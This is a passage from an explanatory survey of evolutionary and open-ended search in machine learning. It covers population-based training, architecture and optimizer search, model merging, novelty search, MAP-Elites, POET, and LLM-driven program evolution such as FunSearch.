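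Agents with evolved rewards clearly beat strong human players, whereas agents that trained against themselves with hand-tuned rewards played worse than those humans. In mixed tournaments, a pair of humans captured on average 16 fewer flags per game than a pair of agents. Two professional game testers practised against one fixed pair of agents for twelve hours and still won only 25% of their games. Faster reactions explain part of the difference, as the agents responded to a new opponent in 258 milliseconds and humans took 559. The agents also tagged opponents more accurately, but they still won more often than people did when the researchers reduced their accuracy to the human level.

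The population also provided the opponents. An agent that plays only against its current self can forget how to beat strategies it no longer meets, and then cycle through the same strategies. DeepMind's *StarCraft II* program, AlphaStar, dealt with this by keeping old versions as opponents, as Oriol Vinyals and colleagues describe in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2019). Three main agents, one for each of the game's species, played against themselves and against a growing league of frozen earlier players, and they more often faced the players that beat them. Other agents, called exploiters, trained to find weaknesses in the main agents or in the league as a whole. An exploiter needed only one trick that worked, not general skill at the game, because its frozen copy stayed in the league until the main agents had learned to counter it.

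AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of ranked human players. Its league gave agents changing competition, which a fixed score does not, but it involved little evolutionary selection. Gradient descent produced nearly all the improvement, and old players stayed in the league instead of being eliminated. Language models mostly train without such a league, on text and on tasks whose answers a program can check, neither of which changes in response to the model.

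### Architectures

The best-known early method for evolving the structure of a network had no inner loop of gradient descent. In *Evolving Neural Networks through Augmenting Topologies* (2002), Kenneth Stanley and Risto Miikkulainen introduced NEAT, which evolves connections and weights together. It starts with networks whose inputs connect directly to their outputs. Mutations change weights, add a connection, or split a connection with a new neuron. Every new piece gets a serial number so that crossover can match up the corresponding parts of two networks with different structures. NEAT also groups similar networks into species, and each network competes mostly within its own species. A new neuron usually makes a network worse at first, and grouping gives evolution time to adjust the network's weights.

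Stanley and Miikkulainen's hardest test of NEAT was balancing two poles on a moving cart without information about speed. NEAT needed about 33,000 trials on average, compared with about 169,000 for the best earlier method in their comparison. Networks for such tasks have only a handful of neurons, but image classifiers have millions of weights, so later researchers trained the weights with gradient descent and evolved only the structure.

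Real, Aggarwal and colleagues at Google used evolution to design image classifiers in *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search* (2018). They fixed the overall network as a stack of repeated modules, called cells, and let evolution design the two kinds of cell. Each cell combines pairs of earlier results five times, using operations such as small image filters. The search starts with 100 random designs, each trained for 25 epochs. In each cycle, the program picks 25 networks at random, copies the design of the most accurate, changes one operation or connection, and trains the new network from scratch. It then removes the oldest network in the population rather than the least accurate.

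Removing the oldest network helps because training is noisy. A mediocre design sometimes scores well by luck, and if the search removed only the worst networks, that design could stay for the whole search and leave many descendants. When every network is soon removed, a design survives only if its copies score well each time they are retrained.

The search trained 20,000 networks on 450 GPUs in about seven days, or just under four GPU-hours per network. The researchers then enlarged the best design and trained it on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 categories. It classified 82.8% correctly, compared with 81.5% for the best hand-designed network of similar size in their comparison and 82.7% for a similarly sized design that reinforcement learning had found in the same search space. A larger version set a record of 83.9%. In five repeated searches with each method, evolution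 improved faster than reinforcement learning early on, but the two ended with similar accuracy. Both beat random search.

That last result looked less impressive a year later. Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, pointed out that earlier studies had tested random search unfairly, either by trying only a few designs or by training every one of them fully. They reduced the computation it needed by using weight-sharing. A single large network contains all the possible operations, and each batch of training data updates only the part used by one randomly drawn design. The program can then score thousands of designs with the shared weights and retrain the best from scratch.

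They compared random search with DARTS, a leading method that uses gradient descent to choose among operations, in the same search space. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs, random search had an error of 2.85% and DARTS 2.76%. On a language test scored by perplexity, where lower is better, random search scored 55.5 and DARTS 55.7. A second run of random search scored 56.5, so luck affected the score more than the choice between the two methods did. A hand-designed network beat both with 54.4.

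Li and Talwalkar did not run evolution themselves. A relative of the evolved classifier had a lower error on CIFAR-10, 2.55%, but it came from a different search space and took 3,150 GPU-days to find, compared with about ten for random search. Their result suggests that much of the success of architecture search came from people who had already filled the search space with good designs, but it doesn't show that evolution adds nothing.

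Most language models still use some form of the transformer, which people designed in 2017. Evolution has made small improvements to it. In *Primer* (2021), David So and colleagues used evolutionary search to look for better transformers, and one change they found was to square the output of the ReLU activation function. NVIDIA used squared ReLU in its Nemotron-4 models in 2024. NVIDIA's later Puzzle method also searches architectures, but it starts from a trained model, scores possible replacements for each block separately, and calculates the best combination for a given speed. It doesn't need evolution or a full training run for every design.

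Language models can now also propose the designs. *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery* (2025) reports that a system of language-model agents ran 1,773 experiments in 20,000 GPU-hours and found 106 designs that improved on its baselines. That is about 11 GPU-hours per experiment, enough to train only small models. Many designs that work in small models lose their advantage in large ones.

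### Learning rules

Architecture search keeps gradient descent fixed as the learning method. In *AutoML-Zero*, Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) asked whether evolution could find a learning method from basic mathematics. Each candidate is a program with three parts, which set up its memory, make a prediction and learn from the right answer. Its instructions come from a list of 65 operations that people typically learn by the end of high school, such as multiplying a vector by a number. The list contains no derivatives or ready-made machine learning operations.

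Good programs are very rare in this space. Even when the task was to fit a straight-line relationship using only the necessary operations, about one random program in ten million did as well as a standard method. Evolution was five times as efficient as random search on that task, and its advantage grew on harder ones. Real and colleagues contrast this space with architecture search, where good solutions are common enough for random search to be competitive.

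In one experiment, small neural networks with random weights generated the target outputs. When every candidate program was tested against the same network, evolution produced a program with that network's weights written into it. When candidates were tested against many different networks, copying weights no longer worked, and evolution produced a two-layer network that learned its weights by backpropagation. The researchers had made the search easier by allowing only operations that such networks need.

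The main experiment removed that help. All the programs began empty, and the task was to tell apart two kinds of object in tiny photographs. In 13 of 20 searches, the best program outperformed a two-layer network trained by gradient descent. The best program overall classified 84.06% of new photographs correctly, compared with 82.22% for the two-layer network. It used several known techniques, including adding noise to the input, rescaling the gradient to a fixed length and combining the weights from many training steps.

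The conditions also shaped the programs. A falling learning rate appeared in all 30 searches when training was limited to ten passes through a small training set, but in three when it was a hundred passes. Still, the programs could not represent convolutions, which nearly all good image classifiers used at the time, and the search would have had to discover each extra layer separately. The search was feasible only because its tasks were tiny. One processor core could evaluate 2,000 to 10,000 candidates a second, so 10,000 cores could evaluate roughly 10¹³ in five days.

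In *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023) kept backpropagation and searched only for the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. They started from AdamW, the version of Adam that most developers use, rather than from nothing. Mutations inserted, deleted or altered a line of the program. Even in this narrower search, the best of two million random programs was much worse than AdamW.

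Each candidate program trained a small network for up to 20 minutes on one of Google's TPU chips, and the whole search took about 3,000 chip-days. The tasks the programs were meant for could be more than 10,000 times larger than these tests. Many searches overfitted, with new programs improving on the small tests but getting worse on larger ones. The researchers therefore tested promising programs on tasks ten times and then a hundred times as large, and kept only those that still beat the baseline.

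The winning program contained several useless steps, among them an inverse sine and a hyperbolic cosine. It also divided a number by the square root of its own square, which is a roundabout way of keeping only its sign. After the researchers had tidied it by hand, the result was Lion. For a weight *w* with gradient *g* and a running average of past gradients *m*, the rule is

$$w \leftarrow w-\eta\left[\operatorname{sign}(0.9\,m+0.1\,g)+\lambda w\right],\qquad m\leftarrow 0.99\,m+0.01\,g,$$

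where *η* is the learning rate and *λ* pulls weights gently towards zero. If *m* is −0.01 and *g* is 0.2, the mixture is 0.011. Only its plus sign counts, so the weight falls by *η*, apart from the small pull. A mixture of 11 would have had the same effect. Lion stores one running average per weight instead of Adam's two, which saves memory.

Lion's gains depended on the task. It raised one image classifier's accuracy on ImageNet from 75.5% to 77.4%, and some image models needed several times less computation to reach a given accuracy. Chen and colleagues also trained language models with up to 7.5 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens. The models trained with Lion predicted text no better than those trained with the standard method, but they did slightly better on a set of language tasks. Google uses Lion to train a model that predicts ad clicks, and MosaicML used it to train its language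 model MPT-7B in 2023.

Later work has both supported and qualified the rule. *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) describes another evolutionary search that found sign-based steps, combined with parts of Adam. The paper presents this as independent evidence, but Lion was already well known when the search's building blocks were chosen, and the candidates trained for only 500 steps. According to *Development of Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025), the abrupt jump of the sign function can stop some models from converging, and a revised version replaces it with a smooth curve.

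AdamW remains the usual choice for language models. Its most successful recent rival is Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues designed by hand in 2024. Moonshot AI adapted it in 2025 to train Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters. In *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2025), Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind used gradient descent in the outer loop as well, calculating how changes to a learning rule would affect agents that learned with it. The rule they found beat existing ones on Atari games. Where evolution is still used for such problems, language models increasingly propose the changes, as in Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve.

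### Merging trained models

Evolution can avoid the inner loop if its candidates are already trained. Thousands of public language models are fine-tuned versions of a few base models, and enthusiasts found that mixing the weights of several versions can produce a better one. Suppose a weight is 1.00 in the base model, 1.20 in a version tuned for mathematics and 0.90 in one tuned for Japanese. The changes are +0.20 and −0.10, and adding them to the base at strengths of 0.8 and 0.5 gives 1.00 + 0.16 − 0.05 = 1.11. A common refinement discards many of the changes and, where the remaining ones conflict, keeps only those in the dominant direction.

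People used to choose the mixing strengths by intuition. In *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes* (2024), Akiba, Shing and colleagues at the Tokyo company Sakana AI used an evolution strategy instead. They merged one Japanese model and two English mathematics models, all seven-billion-parameter descendants of Mistral 7B. For each model, the search set the mixing strength and the share of changes to keep, so a recipe had six numbers. Every candidate answered 1,069 school maths problems in Japanese, and its fitness was the share it got right with its reasoning in Japanese. The search stopped after 1,000 candidates.

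| Model | Correct on 250 new problems |
|---|---|
| Japanese source model | 9.6% |
| Mathematics source models | 18.4% and 30.0% |
| Same merging method, standard settings | 35.2% |
| Best source model after fine-tuning on the 1,069 problems | 43.2% |
| Evolved merge | 52.0% |
| Evolved merge with evolved layer order | 55.2% |

One source model failed because it was weak in mathematics, and the others because they were weak in Japanese. Merging helped with both. The search itself added about 17 points compared with standard settings. With 250 problems, chance alone moves a score by about three points either way, which is too little to explain the 17-point gain but could explain the one from 52.0% to 55.2%.

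The last row comes from a second kind of search, which keeps the weights fixed and changes the path a word takes through the layers. A word may pass through some layers of one model, continue in another and return to the first. The program chose which of 192 layer slots to use and how strongly to scale the signals between them. This search alone reached only 36.4%. Merging also has limits that better search doesn't remove. Mixing weights works only for models with the same ancestor, and when Akiba and colleagues added eight irrelevant models to the pool, the score fell from 50.0% to 40.8%.

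Most later work has tried to reduce the computation the search needs. *Model Merging* (2026) describes MERGE³, which evolved maths models for Romanian, Dutch, German and Japanese that were 10 to 20% more accurate than the models they came from. MERGE³ saves computation by testing candidates on a small selection of questions and estimating their full scores from the results. *EvoGM* (2026) criticizes earlier methods for relying on random perturbations, and trains a generator to propose promising mixtures instead. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that Bayesian optimization, which fits a statistical model to the scores so far and uses it to choose the next trial, can match evolution with far fewer evaluations when only mixing strengths vary. That is unsurprising for a recipe of six numbers, but evolution has a better case when the search also includes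 the order of layers.

Commercial developers also merge models. Cohere built Command A (2025) partly by merging versions it had trained separately for different skills. Merging is therefore better established than using evolution to decide how to merge.

### What a population of 100 costs

Without such shortcuts, the outer loop takes the compute of one training run multiplied by the population size and the number of generations. Li and Talwalkar give a figure of four GPU-hours for fully training one small image classifier. Akiba and colleagues estimate that producing one of their source models, by adapting a seven-billion-parameter model to Japanese, took more than 10,000 GPU-hours. The table uses an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour and adds a large language model that costs $100 million to train.

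| One training run | Cost of one run | 100 runs | 50 generations of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small image classifier | $8 | $800 | $40,000 |
| Adapting a model to Japanese | $20,000 | $2 million | $100 million |
| Large language model | $100 million | $10 billion | $500 billion |

Fifty generations is a short search, since the evolved image classifier took 20,000 training runs, or 200 generations of 100. The search also takes a long time, because runs within a generation can happen in parallel but each generation has to wait for the one before. If a run takes three months, 50 generations take twelve and a half years, however many chips are available.

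Population-based training needs only the 100 runs and takes about as long as one of them, but for the large language model those runs would still cost $10 billion. Small or short test runs cost far less, but the candidate that does best in them may not do best in full training. Li and Talwalkar trained four image classifiers for 100 epochs and then for 600. The one that was best after 100 epochs was the worst of the four after 600.

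## Keeping diversity: novelty search, archives and open-ended evolution

Selection on a single score makes the members of a population more alike, so the search can stall on a local peak. Grouping candidates into species, as NEAT does, slows this down but doesn't help much if the score is "deceptive", meaning that it leads towards a dead end. Since 2008 Joel Lehman, Kenneth Stanley, Jeff Clune and others have tried to get round the problem by rewarding candidates for being different, whether or not they score higher.

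### Deception and novelty search

*Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) demonstrated deception with a simulated robot in a maze. A small neural network, evolved by NEAT, steers the robot using sensors for nearby walls and for the rough direction of the goal. The closer to the goal the robot stops, the higher its fitness. On the harder of two maps, dead ends lead towards the goal, while the real route first takes the robot away from it. Selection therefore fills the population with robots that drive into the dead ends, because they score higher than any robot that has only started along the real route.

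Novelty search uses the same algorithm but replaces the fitness score:

1. The program runs each robot and records its behaviour, which here means only the place where it stops.
2. It compares that place with the stopping places of the current population and of an archive of earlier robots.
3. The robot's novelty is its average distance from the *k* nearest of these,

$$\rho(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathrm{dist}(x,\mu_i).$$

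4. The most novel robots become parents, and any robot whose novelty exceeds a threshold joins the archive.

Suppose three earlier robots stopped in a dead end at map positions (9, 1), (9, 2) and (8, 1), and *k* is 3. A new robot that stops at (8, 2) has a novelty of 1.1. One that stops in an unexplored corridor at (2, 6) has a novelty of 8.2 and is far more likely to reproduce, even if it is much further from the goal. The program checks whether a robot has reached the goal only to determine when to end the search.

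On the hard map, novelty search found a robot that reached the goal in 39 of 40 runs. The search that rewarded closeness to the goal succeeded in only three, no better than random selection, which succeeded in four. On the easier map, novelty search and the closeness-based search always succeeded, but novelty search needed about 18,000 evaluations on average, compared with 56,000 for the other. Lehman and Stanley also applied novelty search to a simulated two-legged robot, which learned to walk further than robots selected for distance.

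The researchers may have helped the search by choosing stopping places as the behaviour to vary, because the goal is a place and a search that spreads over all places must eventually find it. Further runs support this only in part. When the program recorded 200 points along each robot's path, which allows far more ways to be different, the search solved the maze about as quickly. Lehman and Stanley credit this to NEAT, which starts with small networks and so tends to produce simple behaviours before chaotic ones. But when the program recorded only the distance to the goal, robots in different parts of the maze counted as the same, and success fell to 11 runs in 40.

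Novelty search also needs a bounded space. When two outer walls of the maze were removed, robots could always be novel by wandering into new parts of the empty area outside. Novelty search then succeeded in five of 100 runs, and the ordinary search succeeded in two. Most real problems have far more room for useless novelty than a walled maze does.

### MAP-Elites

Later methods keep a score but limit which candidates compete with one another. Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Clune introduced the best-known of them, MAP-Elites, in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (2015). The user picks a few features of interest and divides their ranges into a grid. Each cell stores an elite, the highest-scoring candidate found so far whose features fall in that cell. The program repeatedly picks an elite at random, mutates it, scores the offspring and measures its features. The offspring enters the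 cell that matches its features if that cell is empty or the offspring outscores the elite there.

Suppose the candidates are walking robots, the features are height and weight, and the score is speed in metres per second:

| | Short | Medium | Tall |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Light** | 3.0 | 2.2 | empty |
| **Heavy** | 1.4 | 1.9 | 0.8 |

The program mutates the heavy robot of medium height and gets a tall, heavy robot with a speed of 1.1. This robot replaces the previous elite in its cell, which had a speed of 0.8. A mutation of the new elite produces a tall, light robot with a speed of only 0.5, which is kept because its cell was empty. A search that kept only the fastest robots would have discarded both. The grid keeps them as stepping stones, and a descendant of the tall, light robot may eventually outrun the short one.

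The finished grid is useful in itself. In *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2015), Antoine Cully and colleagues used MAP-Elites in simulation to collect thousands of different gaits for a six-legged robot. When they damaged the real robot, it tried promising gaits from the collection and, in under two minutes, found one that worked.

Filling a grid takes a lot of computation because every cell needs its own search and each added feature multiplies the number of cells. Dividing each of six features into ten intervals gives a million cells. In *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation*, Vassiliades and Mouret (2018) tried to reduce the number of evaluations. They reasoned that elites with very different behaviour often have similar genomes, so the program can use the differences between two elites to choose its mutations.

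Archives can also help methods that don't use evolution. Go-Explore, by Adrien Ecoffet and colleagues, stored the varied situations it had reached in a video game, returned to one of them and explored from there. It far outscored earlier methods on *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game where rewards are so rare that ordinary reinforcement learning made little progress. The original version relied on restoring saved game states, and a robot can't restore the real world to an earlier state.

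### POET: terrains that evolve with the walkers

In all these methods people supply the problem, and once the search has covered it there is nothing further to find. Open-ended search tries to remove that limit by evolving the problems together with their solutions. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, did this with a simulated two-legged walker. Each terrain has its own agent, a network with about 2,800 weights. The search starts with one flat terrain and repeats three operations:

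1. **New terrains.** The program mutates terrains whose agents already do well, making gaps wider, stumps higher or the ground rougher. It keeps a new terrain only if it is neither too easy nor too hard for the current agents, and gives priority to the most unusual. At most 20 terrains stay active, and the oldest leave first.
2. **Training.** An evolution strategy with 512 perturbed copies improves each agent on its own terrain.
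3. **Transfer.** The program regularly tries every agent on the other terrains. If a visitor does better than the resident, a copy of the visitor takes over.

The researchers then trained new agents directly on terrains that POET had created and solved, using the same evolution strategy. A score of 230 counted as success. On five terrains, the best of five direct runs scored between 14 and 40. These agents lost 100 points if they fell, so they learned to walk up to the first serious obstacle and stand still.

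Gradual training did better. It began on flat ground and made the obstacles larger step by step until they matched the target. This often solved the easiest of three classes of terrain but fell well short on the other two, probably because it lacked transfer, the copying of agents from one terrain to another. With transfer switched off, POET solved none of the hardest class of terrain. In one run with transfer, an agent on flat ground learned to shuffle along on its knees. A copy of it moved to a new terrain with small stumps, where kneeling made it stumble, and it eventually learned to stand up. When the standing agent returned to the flat ground, it replaced the kneeling one and went on to score 349. The kneeling agent, given the same further training, reached only 309.

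Wang and colleagues chose the test terrains from those POET had solved, which favours POET in the comparison. They say it can't guarantee reaching a target chosen in advance. The gradual course also got only as much training as POET had spent on the successful line of ancestors, excluding the branches that led nowhere. A full run produced networks that could only walk, took ten days on 256 processor cores and could involve more than 250 million test walks.

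Later work suggests that evolving the terrains matters more than evolving the agents. In *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022), Jack Parker-Holder and colleagues also mutated environments, including terrains for the same walker, but used gradient-based reinforcement learning to train a single general agent on all of them.

### Clune's AI-generating algorithms

POET was a small example of a much larger plan. Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, contrasted two routes to general AI. In what he called the manual approach, researchers look for the separate pieces that intelligence might need, and someone later has to combine them all. An AI-generating algorithm would instead start simple and produce general AI by itself. TWIML's *Accelerating Intelligence with AI-Generating Algorithms with Jeff Clune* lists its three pillars as searching for architectures, searching for learning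 algorithms, and automatically generating the environments in which agents learn.

Clune had several reasons to think this might be faster. Nobody knows which pieces are necessary or how many there are, and combining dozens of them by hand could be harder than finding them. In machine learning, hand-designed parts have tended to give way to learned ones as computation became cheaper, as happened with the features in image classifiers. Evolution on Earth also shows that a process of this kind can work. In an interview with UBC Computer Science (2021), he described starting with an algorithm that has little intelligence and watching it "bootstrap itself all the way up potentially to AGI".

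This is almost the opposite of Byrnes's view that people will invent the main learning algorithm. Results so far don't fully support either view, since automated searches have improved parts of existing systems, but today's models still depend on designs and text that people produced. Clune has since allowed a role for human data. In the abstract of a talk, *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning via Quality Diversity, Open-Ended and AI-Generating Algorithms*, he still says AI-generating algorithms may be the fastest path, but lists unsupervised pretraining among their likely essential ingredients.

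DeepMind tested the third pillar on a far larger scale than POET in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021). Its program generated about 700,000 games in simulated three-dimensional worlds and chose training tasks to suit each agent's progress. The agents learned by reinforcement learning combined with population-based training, and they earned some reward in nearly all the unfamiliar games that a person could play. Generated environments can therefore produce fairly general skills. But the designers had fixed what the worlds could contain, so the agents could learn to find and move objects but not to read, however long they trained there.

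### Whether search without a goal builds cleaner networks

Another argument for open-ended search concerns the internal structure of the networks it produces. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares networks that produce the same output but reached it in different ways. The evolved networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors chose which of 15 pictures to breed from, and NEAT mutated the small networks that drew them. Visitors did not have to aim for any particular picture.

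Each network draws a picture point by point, taking the position of a point and returning its colour. Drawing any single neuron's activity at every point can show what that neuron does. Kumar and colleagues started with a network that draws a skull. They used gradient descent to train a second network, with the same architecture but new random weights, to draw the same skull, and the two pictures look identical.

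In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers, and separate neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. Changing one weight can open the mouth or make the skull wink. In the trained network, most neurons show irregular patches, symmetry appears only in the output, and changing a weight distorts the picture. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's structure *fractured*, because it stores one regularity in several unconnected pieces, and *entangled*, because changing one feature disturbs others. They suspect that large models also have this structure and that it makes them worse at generalizing, creating and continuing to learn.

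They attribute the difference mainly to the order of discovery. The skull's ancestors were symmetrical long before they looked like faces, so later changes built on symmetry. Gradient descent trained the network directly on the finished picture, and nothing in that training favored learning symmetry first. An earlier experiment by Brian Woolley and Stanley suggests that the fixed goal matters more than the choice of algorithm. When NEAT was given Picbreeder pictures as targets, the networks it evolved needed many more neurons and connections than the originals. Evolution with an ordinary fitness score may therefore produce fractured networks as well.

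The evidence is narrow. The detailed comparisons cover three networks, for a skull, a butterfly and an apple, and the skull network has only 24 distinct internal patterns. People also steered the search, and they like symmetrical pictures. Kumar and colleagues describe their work as a position paper about a toy domain and don't claim that Picbreeder is a better way to train networks. Their evidence from language models is indirect. GPT-3 could add up pencils, pens and erasers but not chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 could do both, which might mean that it used one method of adding for both or that it had been trained on more examples.

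Follow-up work in 2026 mostly used the same pictures:

| Study | What the researchers did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* | Repeatedly trained the three evolved networks on a changed part of their picture and back again | They kept the rest of the picture better than networks trained by gradient descent |
| *Are UFOs Real?* | Added a penalty for irregular internal patterns to gradient descent | Patterns became more regular |
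| *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* | Varied the depth and connections of networks trained by gradient descent | Some had a cleaner structure, within a narrow range |
| *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* | Replaced Picbreeder's human visitors with AI models | A skull network was less fractured than the trained one, but had no neat controls for eyes or mouth |

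*Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (Lehman and Stanley, 2026) tests whether clean structure has any practical benefit. Lehman and Stanley trained networks to open the skull's mouth and close it again 30 times, using only part of the picture. The evolved network kept the rest of the face intact, while the trained network's face gradually degraded. Adding spare neurons to the evolved networks made them forget more. Most of the changes came from adjusting one weight in the evolved network, which gave it an advantage, but it also did better on two changes made by an image-editing model. The evolved network too forgot badly when the target was an X painted on one side of the skull. Lehman and Stanley also co-wrote the original study, so this isn't an independent check.

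Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, support the claim that structure matters but weaken the case for evolution. They trained a small second network to compress the main network's internal patterns, and penalized the main network when its patterns were hard to compress. They tested this on modular division, where a transformer memorizes its training examples long before it can solve new ones. The penalty cut the transformer's training steps needed to solve new ones about twelvefold, not counting the work of training the second network. Kumar and colleagues had suggested that clean structure might require open-ended search, but here gradient descent moved towards it with a better-chosen penalty. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) suggests that gradient descent can also do this with a better-chosen architecture. Nobody has yet shown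 either effect in a large language model.

### The dispute over measuring open-endedness

No artificial system has shown the unbounded growth in complexity that researchers in open-ended evolution hope for. In Tierra, a simulation from the early 1990s, self-copying programs competed for space in a computer's memory. Parasites evolved, then programs immune to them, but after a while little new appeared. In PolyWorld, simulated animals evolved foraging and flocking, but new developments also became less frequent.

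Mark Bedau, Norman Packard and colleagues devised a test for open-ended evolution that counts how many new traits persist and spread more than they would if selection were random. A simulation called Geb passes the test, but its creatures are far less varied and complex than living things. Either the test is too easy, or open-endedness as the test defines it is less impressive than it sounds.

Researchers also disagree about what to count. Bedau's test counts adaptations, while Lehman and Stanley, in *Abandoning Objectives*, count the continued production of new forms, useful or not. They draw on biologists such as Gould, who argued that complexity rose largely by drift, because life began near the minimum possible complexity and had more room to become complex than simpler. If that is right, novelty search captures the essential process. But if complex organs needed sustained selection,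 as Pinker and Bloom argued about the eye, searching for novelty alone will produce mostly useless forms.

In *Enhanced POET* (2020), Wang and colleagues proposed a more practical measure, which counts the new environments that a system has both created and solved. The original POET slowed down by this measure, partly because its terrains could vary in only a few ways, while the improved version was still progressing when the experiment ended. A finite run can't show that progress would continue forever, and the count doesn't measure whether agents learn anything from the thousandth terrain that they didn't learn from the first hundred.

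Edward Hughes and colleagues at Google DeepMind defined open-endedness relative to an observer in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024). A system is open-ended for an observer if its new products remain hard to predict, but studying more of the earlier ones would help the observer predict any given product. Random noise doesn't qualify because studying earlier noise doesn't help predict later noise. The definition matches the intuition that good science is surprising but understandable. Whether a system counts as open-ended therefore depends on who observes it and for how long.

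### Language models as judges of what is interesting

An open-ended search has to reject most of what it could do next, because many new tasks are pointless, such as collecting five stones after collecting four. Picbreeder relied on people to choose what was interesting, which is slow, and formulas for novelty don't measure whether a task is interesting. In *OMNI* (2023), Jenny Zhang and colleagues, including Lehman, Stanley and Clune, therefore asked a language model which tasks were interesting, given those an agent had already mastered. Agents trained this way learned more than agents that chose tasks at random or only by how fast they were improving. *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), the successor to *OMNI*, also has a language model write the code for new environments.

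Such a judge can choose very differently from a human one. Earle and colleagues tried to rerun Picbreeder, letting AI models that can interpret images choose which pictures to breed (*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, 2026). One small Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, tended to fill the archive with abstract, psychedelic patterns, although it also found skull-like shapes. Earle and colleagues consider the results promising but still call building a credibly open-ended artificial system an open problem.

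A model learns what counts as interesting from human writing and pictures, so it is probably good at judging things people have already thought about and less reliable on discoveries that nobody has named yet. *Automating the Search for Artificial Life* (2024), by Kumar and colleagues at Sakana AI and elsewhere, ranked 262,144 simple simulated worlds by how long each kept producing images that an image-recognition model registered as new, and identified some that did so for longer than the Game of Life. This ranking has the same difficulty, because it can only reflect differences that the model could recognize.

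Several companies now fund this research. Stanley, Lehman and Sheppard work at Lila Sciences, which develops AI and automated laboratories for scientific discovery. Sakana AI bases much of its research on evolution, and Google DeepMind has had a team devoted to open-endedness. None of them has announced a leading model that open-ended search produced from scratch. Sakana AI and Google DeepMind also keep archives of varied candidates in systems that evolve programs or AI agents. Tests can score each candidate in these systems, and much less depends on a judge's taste.

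## Evolving programs with language models as the source of mutations

Computer programs are hard to evolve because changing a random character usually stops them from running. Genetic programming avoids this by building programs from a restricted set of parts, but most of the offspring still do worse than their parents. A language model trained on a large amount of human code can read a working program and suggest changes a programmer might try, such as a better starting guess or a faster inner loop. In code evolution, the model supplies the mutations, while an evaluator still scores the results and selection still picks the parents.

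In *Evolution through Large Models* (2022), Joel Lehman and colleagues, then at OpenAI, compared mutations made by a language model with ordinary genetic-programming mutations. They put up to five bugs into a short program for four-bit parity and counted how often a single mutation repaired it. The success rate of ordinary mutations fell exponentially with the number of bugs and reached zero at five, while the language model's rate hardly fell until the fifth bug.

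Language models still often write broken code. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) report in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* that 38% of the programs GPT-5 mini wrote from scratch for one network-planning task returned an error instead of a score. Evolutionary search can still work despite these failures because the evaluator discards them automatically.

### FunSearch

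*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) introduced FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that evolves one short function inside a larger program that people have written. One of the problems it worked on was bin packing. Items of different sizes arrive one at a time, each has to go straight into a bin, and the goal is to use as few bins as possible. The researchers wrote the code that puts each item into the bin with the highest score, and FunSearch evolved the function that calculates the scores. It started from best fit, a standard rule that picks the fullest bin that still has room.

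FunSearch keeps its functions in separate populations, called islands. For each mutation, it picks an island, draws two functions from it, labels the lower-scoring one version 0 and the other version 1, and prompts the language model to write version 2. If the new function runs in time and gives valid output, FunSearch adds it to that island. Every four hours, FunSearch empties the worse half of the islands and restarts each with the best function from a surviving island.

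To choose parents, the program groups functions that score the same on every test input. It picks group *i*, with average score *s*ᵢ, with a probability proportional to

$$e^{s_i/T}.$$

With *T* = 1, a group that scores two points higher than another is about seven times as likely to be picked. *T* falls as an island fills up, so selection favors high-scoring groups more strongly, and then *T* resets. Within a group, shorter functions are more likely to be picked.

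In one standard set of bin-packing problems, bins hold 150 units and items range from 20 to 100. Suppose an item of size 30 arrives when one bin has 45 units left and another has 90. Best fit puts it in the first bin and leaves a gap of 15, too small for any item. The evolved rules use a nearly full bin only if the fit is very tight. Otherwise they usually put the item in a bin with more room, which in this case leaves 60 units free.

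Romera-Paredes and colleagues compared the number of bins each rule used with a theoretical minimum. On the smallest standard problems, best fit used 5.81% more bins than the minimum and the evolved rule used 5.30% more. On the largest, best fit used 4.94% more and the evolved rule 2.47% more, although the rule had been evolved only on small problems. With 100,000 items whose sizes resembled real scheduling jobs, the excess was 3.79% for best fit and 0.03% for the evolved rule. Best fit is a modest baseline, since rules from earlier genetic programming had matched it, and had beaten it when they could use information about past items.

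FunSearch's best-known result is a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, where the largest previously known had 496. A cap set is a collection of points with no three on a line, chosen from a grid with three positions in each direction. Only four of 140 runs found one this large, whereas every run on bin packing beat the baseline.

FunSearch evolves a short program that generates the list of points, rather than the list itself. The program is a compressed description of the list, as a genome is of a brain. On a related problem, a few lines of code produced a collection of more than 200,000 points. People can also read these programs, and the researchers noticed a symmetry in one. They restricted the search to symmetrical solutions and got better results.

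### How AlphaEvolve works

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe FunSearch's successor, which does much larger jobs with far fewer attempts:

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| What it evolves | One Python function of up to 20 lines | Whole files of up to hundreds of lines, in any language |
| Programs the model has to write | Millions | Thousands |
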